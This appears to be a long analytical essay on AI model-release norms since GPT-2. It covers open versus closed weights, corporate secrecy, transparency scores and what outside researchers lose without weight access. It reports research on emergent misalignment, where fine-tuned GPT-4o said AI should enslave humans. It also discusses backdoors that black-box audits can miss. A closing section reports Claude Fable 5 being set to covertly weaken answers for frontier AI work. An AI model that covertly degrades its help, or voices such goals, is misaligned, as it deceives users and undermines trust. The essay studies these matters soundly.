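On 20 August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* noted that nobody had yet published a model the size of the full GPT-2. Two days later, Gokaslan and his fellow student Vanya Cohen published one. It did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests, but better than the version OpenAI had just released.

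In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that the delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had copied it, so many other people could too. They also said that large language models were the best available tool for detecting text written by such models, and they wanted other researchers to have one to build on. Like the Grover team, they had hoped to study GPT-2 itself but had not got access. They emailed some of its creators for technical advice and received no reply.

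The students built OpenGPT-2 by adapting Grover's code. That code came from a group that had followed OpenAI in withholding the weights of its largest model but had shared its code, which gave the students much of what they needed to end the delay.

The students first wrote that their project had used $500,000 of donated computing. One reader asked whether "you can too", in the post's title, applied only to people with that much money. The students later removed the figure, and the revised post puts a single training run at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the team had wasted most of the $500,000, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. He thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. That estimate assumes that the person gets everything right the first time, and Leahy had used several times as much computing without producing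 a good copy.

According to Gokaslan, Google was happy to help but asked the students to release their model quietly, because it didn't want another story like Leahy's or headlines about the company handing out "dangerous compute".

### Why Salesforce refused

Salesforce, a business software company, released the language model CTRL in September. CTRL let users choose the kind of text they wanted, including posts in the style of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Some researchers had dismissed the fears about GPT-2 because it was so hard to control in this way. Salesforce asked people not to use CTRL for purposes including violence and hate, but acknowledged that this request had no legal force.

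Salesforce gave three main reasons for releasing CTRL: other scientists needed it to reproduce the results, people working on defences needed it too, and scientists could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Shevlane thinks the third reason is arguably circular, because Salesforce was using researchers' inability to restrain themselves as an excuse for not restraining itself. Salesforce's researchers also pointed out that a model's effects depend on what people do with it later. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, whereas adapting a smaller published model, Google's BERT, to answer questions cost about $3.

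Robin, at OpenAI, drew the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. If training is expensive and adapting is cheap, the organisation that pays for the training has a rare chance to influence how people use the model, which it loses by publishing the weights. This is the better argument while few others can afford the training, but in 2019 even students could, because Google was paying.

Salesforce did copy OpenAI in one respect, by treating the release as an ethical decision that it had to explain. It consulted the Partnership on AI and wrote that the experts there drew on values "from across society". But the Partnership's staff only gave Salesforce a list of questions, such as why it might, a year later, regret publishing. Salesforce answered them in private and sent back a summary of its conclusions. The staff neither recommended releasing the model nor consulted the Partnership's member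 organisations. When Shevlane asked to see the answers, Salesforce said they were confidential.

### How much time the delay bought

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) puts the delay at nine months, from OpenAI's announcement to its final release. Shevlane counts from the announcement until someone with bad intentions could have downloaded a comparable model from anyone, which he puts at about four to seven months. His measure is the one that matters for safety. The Brown students released their model a little over six months after the announcement, and the lower figure makes sense given how easily a stranger could have got the largest Grover from Zellers.

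That is still longer than some people expected. An assistant professor at New York University had told the press that one person with enough computing could reproduce GPT-2 within a month or two. By late August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, and it knew of none that had published a full-sized copy. Some of them were presumably holding back on purpose, but others may just have had proprietary systems they never meant to publish. OpenAI said such systems made these conversations difficult, and Solaiman and colleagues admit that the company was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got.

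Even if most groups had held back, the delay couldn't have lasted long, because any one group could end it by releasing a similar model. Nearly 500 organisations had papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2020. Most papers came from universities, which have little power to stop their researchers from publishing. Cameron told Shevlane that the number of similar models in circulation contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2. OpenAI had said publicly that it was keeping to its plan. Both may be true, but with those copies available, withholding the model would have protected little.

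The delay may also have encouraged some of the copying. Five years later, Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that he suspected there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had simply published GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. He named Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL as examples. Shevlane's interviews support this for the first two, although Zellers and the Brown students talked more about their lack of access than about proving a point. Leahy had told Shevlane that making something off limits made it more enticing.

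Publishing the full model in February might have led to fewer copies, but it would have given everybody access immediately. The more serious worry is that researchers who were shut out of GPT-2 built something better suited to misuse. Grover may be an example, since its creators turned to their own model when they learned how little access OpenAI was offering. If OpenAI had given more researchers the weights under contract, as Zelikman had suggested for non-profit institutions, it might have removed one motive for making copies while keeping the model off the public internet. It would also have increased the risk of a leak.

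Clark now thinks the attempt at control was close to hopeless. By his rough calculation, a model that cost perhaps $100,000 to train in 2019 cost no more than $500 by 2024. A few months' delay may still have been useful, since OpenAI only wanted to give people time to prepare. But the falling cost means that a precedent for delay can't serve as a permanent restriction, at least for a model of GPT-2's size.

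### Quiet decisions at the large companies

In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, published in October 2019 before OpenAI released the full model, the law professor Rebecca Crootof called the company a "norm entrepreneur", meaning someone who tries to establish a new standard of behaviour. She wrote that it had already influenced the Partnership on AI, Hugging Face, the Grover team, AI21 and Leahy. Her list is accurate about their first decisions, but it leaves out the Brown students and Salesforce, who had already published their models. The Grover team had also released its largest version in September, on the grounds that other large models were now public. At the end of the year, CSET noted that the field had not agreed on any firm norms.

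Crootof also answered the worry that companies would use safety as a cover for selfish secrecy. Developers can describe what a system does and why they are withholding it without publishing the system, so outsiders can judge the reasons and criticise any that are obviously weak. OpenAI more or less did this with GPT-2. The big companies that withheld models afterwards said much less, which makes it hard to tell whether they were following OpenAI.

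Cameron, who worked at OpenAI, claimed that Nvidia withheld Megatron's weights to avoid bad publicity. Cameron also told Shevlane that OpenAI had "changed the press dynamics" by talking so loudly about the risks that other companies could no longer present a new model as harmless. This is plausible, and Cameron was in touch with policy staff at other companies, but Cameron also had an interest in believing that OpenAI's decision had mattered. Robin suggested a simpler factor, that a company selling chips gains more from publishing training code than weights. If so, Nvidia might have withheld the weights whatever OpenAI had done.

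Cameron also attributed Microsoft's decision to withhold Turing-NLG to concerns about text generation. Microsoft had its own reasons to be nervous. Solaiman and colleagues recall that in 2016 it had to withdraw and apologise for Tay, a chatbot that internet trolls had taught to post offensive messages. In late 2019 its researchers released another chatbot, DialoGPT, without the small piece of code needed to produce replies, and warned that the model could give offensive or biased answers. The precaution was rather symbolic, since one of the researchers linked to other people's versions of the missing code on the project's page.

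Google did give a public reason for holding back Meena, a chatbot trained on social media conversations. It said it was still working on safety and bias and might make the model available in the following months. Facebook reportedly withheld a poker-playing program, Pluribus, because people could use it to cheat online. Both reasons would apply even if OpenAI had never delayed GPT-2. Shevlane includes all three companies among those that quietly withheld models because of risk, but he couldn't get interviews with the people who made these decisions.

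That leaves four who themselves connected their caution to OpenAI's example or to the reaction it had caused: Hugging Face, AI21, the Grover team and Leahy. OpenAI may have influenced the others, but there is no proof that it did.

Shevlane has a reasonable explanation for why large companies found it easier than universities to hold back. Companies review papers before publication and can block them, and they employ lawyers, publicists and policy staff who worry about what could go wrong. They can also use these controls to stop research for worse reasons. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked the researcher Timnit Gebru to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that Google wanted to suppress criticism.

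The dates also suggest that Google and Microsoft were not simply imitating OpenAI when they withheld Meena and Turing-NLG. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019, so a company that was only following its schedule could have released a model of that size from then on. Google and Microsoft were withholding larger models in early 2020, after the end of the pause that Hugging Face and AI21 had respected. Concern about risk may fully explain this, but both companies also had products that such models could improve.

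## Whether later secrecy came from precedent or from commerce

In May 2020, six months after publishing the full GPT-2, OpenAI described its next language model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, but it did not release GPT-3's weights. In June it began offering access through an API, and in September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the model itself, while other customers had to use the API.

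When OpenAI launched the API, it gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few people could afford to run such a large model, so small businesses would get more use out of a hosted service. OpenAI could also cut off anyone who misused GPT-3, and misuse was the only one of these concerns that carried over from GPT-2.

OpenAI was already looking for money during the GPT-2 dispute. In March 2019, a month after announcing GPT-2, it created a company that could take investment and pay investors a limited return. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI still published the full GPT-2 in November, but few people would have paid for it. GPT-3 could do useful work after seeing a few examples in the prompt, so it had customers. OpenAI very likely would not have given it away in 2020 even if it had published the full GPT-2 in February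 2019. The earlier dispute probably made the decision easier to defend, since OpenAI had already spent months explaining why a developer might want to control who uses a language model.

With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld both technical details and the model itself. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size and architecture, which the GPT-2 paper had given, as well as the hardware, training data and training method. The report cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

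Google also became more secretive, but it seems to have been reacting more to ChatGPT than to OpenAI's secrecy. In April 2022 Google published a long paper on its language model PaLM, including the size (540 billion parameters) and how it trained the model. In May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report, it withheld the size of PaLM 2 in its paper on that model. But the Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told staff in February 2023, before the GPT-4 report, to hold papers back until Google had turned the work into products. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT three months earlier, using a type of model that Google's researchers had invented and published in 2017.

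In April 2025 the Financial Times reported further limits on publishing at Google DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. The laboratory had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. Some of the scientists also said it had become reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look bad. OpenAI had delayed the full GPT-2 for nine months to give outsiders time to prepare for misuse, whereas DeepMind's delay mostly gives Google time to use the research before its competitors do.

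### What imitation, commerce and risk each predict

All three explanations predict that secrecy would increase after 2019, so the order of events isn't evidence for one over another. They differ in their predictions about what developers would hide and what would make developers stop hiding it.

| Explanation | What developers withhold | When they open up |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The same things as the developer they follow | When that developer opens up |
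| Commercial value | Whatever earns money or would help rivals | When giving the model away brings in more than selling access |
| Real risk | Whatever would help someone cause harm | When tests show little danger, or equally capable models are already public |

The developers who followed OpenAI in 2019 are a good test of whether GPT-2 set a lasting precedent for secrecy, because four of them connected their caution to OpenAI's example or the reaction to it. None of the four stayed closed. Hugging Face became the main website for sharing open weights. AI21 Labs sold access to closed models for a few years and then published the weights of its later ones. The Allen Institute for AI, where part of the Grover team worked, now publishes language models together with their training data and code. Connor Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, which released open models.

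The companies that closed their best models, such as Google, have no clear link to OpenAI's example in 2019. They had products to protect, but they also had the most capable models, so separating commercial motives from concern about risk requires looking at what they withheld.

### What the Transparency Index shows

The best source for this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 100 pieces of information that a company could make public about its flagship model. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing and labour that went into the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 how people use it and what the company does about misuse. A company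 gets one point for each item it discloses well enough.

Two researchers score every item separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025, they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores. The companies can then challenge the results or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points that year.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average out of 100 | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
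| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | What the researchers could find in public |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports from the companies, including new disclosures |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from 7 companies, a search of public information for the other 6 |

The three averages are not really comparable, so they don't reliably show a brief improvement followed by a collapse. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to fill in a report, which led them to make new information public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. For 2025 the researchers kept 9 items unchanged, adapted 36, making several of them stricter, and wrote 55 new ones. For instance, a company could earn a point in 2024 for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies also changed, and the 2025 edition added xAI,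 which scored 14.

Comparing the same companies removes one of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, about half its score, Mistral lost 37 and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon, Google and Anthropic lost between 2 and 6. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. A stricter test could explain some of these drops, but it wouldn't obviously lower Meta's score by five times as much as Google's.

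In a few cases, a company also stopped disclosing something it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left out all three in 2025. Such cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the averages, but the index didn't exist before 2023, so it can't show what changed in the years just after GPT-2.

The individual items are more useful than the totals for telling whether companies withheld information for commercial reasons or because of risk. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models, and only IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, said what their models had cost. Knowing how much water a data centre used doesn't help anyone misuse a model, but energy and cost figures help competitors estimate how much computing went into it.

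Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores attract customers, while published risks could bring lawsuits. They also think copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The risk of lawsuits is a financial reason for secrecy unrelated to OpenAI's example or to competition.

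Commerce can also make companies more open. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and Writer and AI21 came next. All three sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what is in a model because they take on some of the risk when they build it into their own products.

Risk is harder to dismiss as a reason for secrecy about the largest models. Wan and colleagues note that companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders think took the most computing to train. These models are probably both the most valuable and the most dangerous.

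The index offers a little evidence for imitation. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 items. Two companies with their scores, 35 and 46, would match on about 51 items if each disclosed items at random. Part of the difference arises because some items, such as publishing terms of use, are easy for everyone. The two companies also have similar customers, lawyers and investors to satisfy, and several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Manski's reflection problem therefore also applies here, because we can't tell from the matching results whether one company imitated the other or both acted alike because of what they have in common.

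Secrecy has also grown among developers who publish weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and found that models released with their weights but without the other parts of an open-source release overtook truly open-source models for the first time in 2025. The index by Wan and colleagues gives only one point out of 100 for publishing weights, and it places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half even though all three had published the weights of the models it scored.

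### When safety covers for self-interest

The "pretext problem" is Crootof's term for the worry that companies will use safety as a cover for secrecy. Her remedy of public explanations works best on reasons that "don't pass the laugh test", but most of the reasons companies have given since GPT-2 are more plausible than that.

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding a list of details, without saying which reason applied to which detail. Crootof had suggested that developers consider the size, likelihood, timing and reversibility of a harm, and the benefits they would give up by not publishing. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's possible misuses with the report, so outsiders could judge how dangerous the model was, but not how much hiding the number of parameters improved safety.

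A company can sincerely argue for hiding even that on safety grounds, because publishing a recipe helps other laboratories catch up, and a closer race may leave everyone less time for safety work. But a company protecting its lead would make the same choice. Outsiders can't separate the two motives by looking at the decision, and perhaps the people inside can't either.

Restrictions are stronger evidence of a safety motive when they reduce a company's sales. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, when it could presumably have sold access more widely. OpenAI lost some goodwill among researchers by hiding the size of GPT-4, but no sales.

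A sincere reason for withholding a model can also be wrong. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, highlights a passage in which Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 decision at OpenAI, concedes that people forecasting AI risks have "a poor record" on when harms will arrive and how severe they will be. Researchers lose access to the model whether its developer overestimates a danger or invents it. The difference matters to them mainly because a mistaken developer may change its mind.

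### Developers that went the other way

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as an attempt to build an open version of GPT-3. Its volunteers assembled a large public collection of training text called the Pile, then released models of 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters in 2021 and one of 20 billion in 2022. OpenAI's decision to close GPT-3 therefore led to an open project, just as its delay of GPT-2 had encouraged people to copy that model. The volunteers kept open research going, but their largest model was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, and by then the leading companies were training even larger ones.

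Meta's decision to release its models fits the commercial explanation, since the company earns its money from advertising and would rather not depend on a rival's model. In February 2023 it offered its Llama models to researchers who applied for them, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. That July, a few months after OpenAI had refused to disclose even the size of GPT-4, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and most businesses to use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later explained that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

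Meta also set a precedent with Llama by making it normal to publish a model's weights but not its training data. Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, argued in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (2025) that community norms would largely decide what counted as open source in AI, and that "Llama weights have been that norm". Lambert would have preferred developers to share more of their work.

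In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model of this kind. According to Stanford HAI, Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began publishing the weights of some flagship models.

OpenAI's position shifted as well. On 2 February, Willison (2025) recorded a reply by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a Reddit question about releasing weights. Altman said the company was discussing it and that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

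In August OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in two sizes. State of AI puts its reasoning performance near that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had explained the plan in a thread that Lambert quotes. He wrote that developers, businesses and governments had asked for an open model because some of them wanted to adapt it to special tasks or run it on their own machines with full control of their data. OpenAI would keep offering its frontier models through its API and ChatGPT, so the open model was an added product for customers it couldn't serve with a closed one. An email from 2022 shows that Altman was already thinking about open releases in competitive terms.

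The dates fit both the explanation that DeepSeek set a precedent and OpenAI followed it, and the simpler one that OpenAI was losing customers to free models. Anyone who rejects the precedent argument about GPT-2 because commerce explains the later secrecy should be equally careful about crediting DeepSeek's example with the later openness.

A company can make money by giving weights away. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling the "stack" around them, which is the cloud computing and other services people need to use a model. Microsoft, which also sells cloud computing, took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020. In July 2026 it published an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which compares open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet.

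### Where the main developers stand in late 2026

The most capable American models are closed. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) attributes this to how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make money, which depends on controlling the weights. Google, Meta and Nvidia still publish some open-weight models, but these trail the Chinese ones on tests of coding and general ability.

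| Developer | Strongest models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | gpt-oss has open weights |
| Anthropic | Closed | Closed |
| Google | Closed | Some open weights |
| Meta | Closed | Some open weights |
| Alibaba | Closed (Qwen4-Max) | Many open weights |
| DeepSeek | Open weights | Open weights |
| Moonshot AI | Open weights (Kimi K3) | Open weights |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open weights (Inkling) | Open weights |

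Meta's change is the most striking. It had argued publicly for three years that open models were better, but its own example did not stop it from withholding the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, in 2026.

Former OpenAI staff have instead chosen open release. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which released Inkling in July 2026. The Atlantic Council calls this 975-billion-parameter model the largest and strongest open-weight release from a Western laboratory, though still behind the best Chinese ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had left the market for open-weight models mostly empty, so a newcomer had a reason to release one.

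Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), and contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships that had open weights. But Alibaba had also offered Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025, so the change is less sharp than this contrast suggests. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of Bloomberg's report, adds that Alibaba promised to open smaller models in the series soon. The company had also strengthened its safeguards after incidents that raised fears about open-weight models and cyberattacks.

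Commerce, risk and pressure from the Chinese government could each help explain this decision. Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba and two other developers to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models that contain restricted technology and are deployed overseas, but not access through an API. A Chinese company that sells only API access would therefore avoid them. But Alibaba closed its first Max models well before any of this, which suggests that commerce was at least part of the reason.

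Analysts disagree about how far China will go in closing its models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft controls suggested Beijing might move away from its long support for open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, had already predicted that people would no longer be able to download China's most powerful models freely.

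But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that observers had been expecting a crackdown since R1 and "the open releases have kept coming". The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was only making clear that it could cut off the supply. The early signs fit this view. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that by 22 October DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

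Many other projects depend on what these few companies decide. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes a count of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed how they were building their models, 23 started at least partly from weights someone else had published.

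## What outside researchers lose when weights are withheld

When Zhang warned about GPT-2, he assumed that research would suffer once outsiders could no longer build on the best models or check claims about them. If outsiders can do most of their work through a company's website or API, a precedent for closed release does much less harm than he feared. The loss depends on the kind of study. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice needs only its answers, but someone looking for the part of the network that produces the difference needs the weights.

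### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) sorts access by how much of a system outsiders can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they have the weights, so they can fine-tune the model and see its activations (the numbers the network computes while handling an input) and gradients (how the output would change if each number changed slightly). Many "grey-box" arrangements fall in between, such as an API that also returns the probability of each word. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for access to information about how the developer built and uses the model.

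The table roughly follows this scheme but puts fine-tuning through an interface in its own row, because companies sometimes sell it without showing customers anything inside the model.

| What outsiders get | Studies it permits | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Bias and safety tests, benchmark scores, new ways of prompting | Any view of how the model reached its answer |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Tests for hidden abilities and for how easily safety training comes off | Any view of what the fine-tuning changed |
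| Internal activations through an interface | Much of interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work inside | A copy to keep |
| Full weights | All of the above, stronger automated attacks, new methods that alter the model, exact replication years later | Training data and development records |
| Training data, code and records | Tracing faults to the data, checking whether the model has seen the test questions | The model itself, unless the developer also shares the weights |

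A company could in principle let outsiders run any test they like on its servers without letting them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. It allows every technique on their list that a download allows, except copying the model. Researchers therefore don't have to lose much when weights are withheld, but they still need a copy to repeat an experiment five years later, when the company may no longer run the model.

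Even with the weights, researchers can't study everything about a model. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of 16 models trained on the same public text in the same order, with 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. Researchers could use these to study when a model starts to memorise a particular passage. They can't do this with Meta's Llama models, because Meta hasn't published the training data. Some of the problems people blame on closed release therefore also apply to most open-weight models.

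Most outside audits of closed commercial models had used only black-box access when Casper and colleagues wrote. Auditors with only this access have to guess which inputs to try, and there are far too many to try them all, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves. They also can't test the model separately from the filters around it. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the model itself may have refused, or a filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if somebody steals the weights, since the thief won't be running the filter. A developer who knows what the auditors will ask can also change the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

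These are good reasons to want more access, but Casper and colleagues reviewed other people's methods. They didn't give matched groups of auditors different levels of access and count the faults each group found, so it's unclear how many serious problems black-box audits miss.

### When a hosted model changes or disappears

The clearest harm is to replication. Many researchers used OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing computer code, through an API. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down within days. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that nobody would be able to reproduce the results of about a hundred papers that had used it. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept Codex available through its researcher access programme. If researchers had had a copy of the weights, they could have kept running Codex without OpenAI's agreement.

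A company can also replace a model while keeping its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor then noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version answered "prime" for almost any number and the June version answered "composite", so the drop came from a change in GPT-4's default answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. In a later version of the study that included composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

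This is quite good evidence of a replication problem, though poor evidence that GPT-4 got worse. Someone who repeated a March experiment in June could have got the opposite result without making any mistake. Companies can reduce the problem by offering dated versions of a model, as OpenAI did here, but only while they keep those versions running.

Closed models also make contamination harder to rule out. A test is contaminated if its questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed 255 papers on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and estimated that researchers had exposed the models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks in a year. They did this mostly by pasting questions into the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on conversations.

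Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained on those samples, and they would need the training data, not just the weights, to find out. But researchers who download a model can test it on their own computers without sending the questions to its developer.

### What open models add

Researchers can make some discoveries without access to a model's weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

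Explaining the effect required more access to the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced it in small open-weight models, one with only half a billion parameters. They then found a pattern in one misaligned model's activations. Removing it suppressed most of the bad behaviour, both in that model and in others they had fine-tuned on different data. Outsiders couldn't run this experiment on GPT-4o, but OpenAI's researchers had access to its internals and published a related explanation that year.

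Open models partly make up for closed ones, and small models are cheaper to study. The substitution works only if the open model behaves like the closed one. That was roughly true in this case, but researchers can't assume it for abilities that appear only in the strongest closed models. One successful line of research is also weak evidence of how much of the field would stop if nobody published weights.

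### Research that needs only outputs

Some very influential research has needed only a model's answers. Kojima and colleagues (2022) introduced a new method, adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems. In a test for bias, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) asked GPT-3 to continue a sentence about two Muslims, and the completions were violent in 66% of cases. Adding positive adjectives to the prompt reduced this to 20%.

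*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing outputs and treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. Auditors can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times, which they can't do with a human decision-maker. They can also use the same test on systems that work completely differently inside. Black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

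This argument is persuasive for many social questions. A rejected job applicant is affected by what the hiring system did, and an auditor can establish that by testing the system. Many academics also couldn't afford to run the largest models even if they had the weights, as the cost of the chips for Llama 3.1 405B shows. But companies have an interest in exaggerating the argument. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code for checking an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

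Researchers who test outputs also rely on the company to be honest about what it is running. If it secretly changes the model for certain questions, the tests still correctly describe the answers users receive to those questions, but researchers will attribute the effects of that change to the model itself.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction

This became a practical problem in June 2026. Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and on 9 June it released a stronger successor in two forms with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 was available to a few trusted partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has additional safeguards, was available to everyone else. When someone asked Fable 5 for risky help with cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

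Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities, that it would make the model less effective for some AI development work without telling users. It has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The passage covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as building the software for a model's main stage of training, spreading that training over many machines, or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness with methods that included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which push the network's activations in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

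Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) kept the company's main reason, that Fable 5 might speed up developers whose models were as dangerous as Anthropic's but had weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, and that the safeguards would also work on the people most willing to break those terms.

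Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could give users a deliberately weakened answer without their knowing, Fortune (2026) reported, and researchers were furious. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert calling the policy "appalling". In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described it as the damaging part of Anthropic's safety story. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it was "shockingly hostile" to weaken help with machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* also quotes the blogger Robert Scoble, who said he had never seen the AI community so angry about a major new model.

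Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided about GPT-2, suggested the opposite policy. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI that improves itself, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier development and let everyone else use it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed on 10 June to make the safeguards visible and apologised for getting the balance wrong.

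Anthropic revised the system card the next day. The company still restricted the same kinds of work but stopped secretly weakening the answers. In its apps, Opus 4.8 would answer these requests instead, and the user would see which model had answered. Through the API, Anthropic would block the request and give a reason, unless the customer had arranged for another model to take over.

Some accounts of the episode are wrong about the original restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that Fable 5 had silently switched to a weaker model, but Anthropic had specifically ruled out a switch. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) confuses the hidden safeguard with the one against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Anthropic had listed distillation among the subjects with safeguards visible to users.

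The secrecy was worse for research than an open refusal would have been. If a doctoral student used Fable 5 to program a new way of training a model across many chips, and the program ran slowly, the idea might be bad or Anthropic might have weakened the code. A refusal would have delayed the student, but secretly weakened code could have put a false negative result in a thesis. Anthropic expected to affect only three requests in 10,000, but people doing this kind of work couldn't tell which ones, so they had reason to doubt many more of their results.

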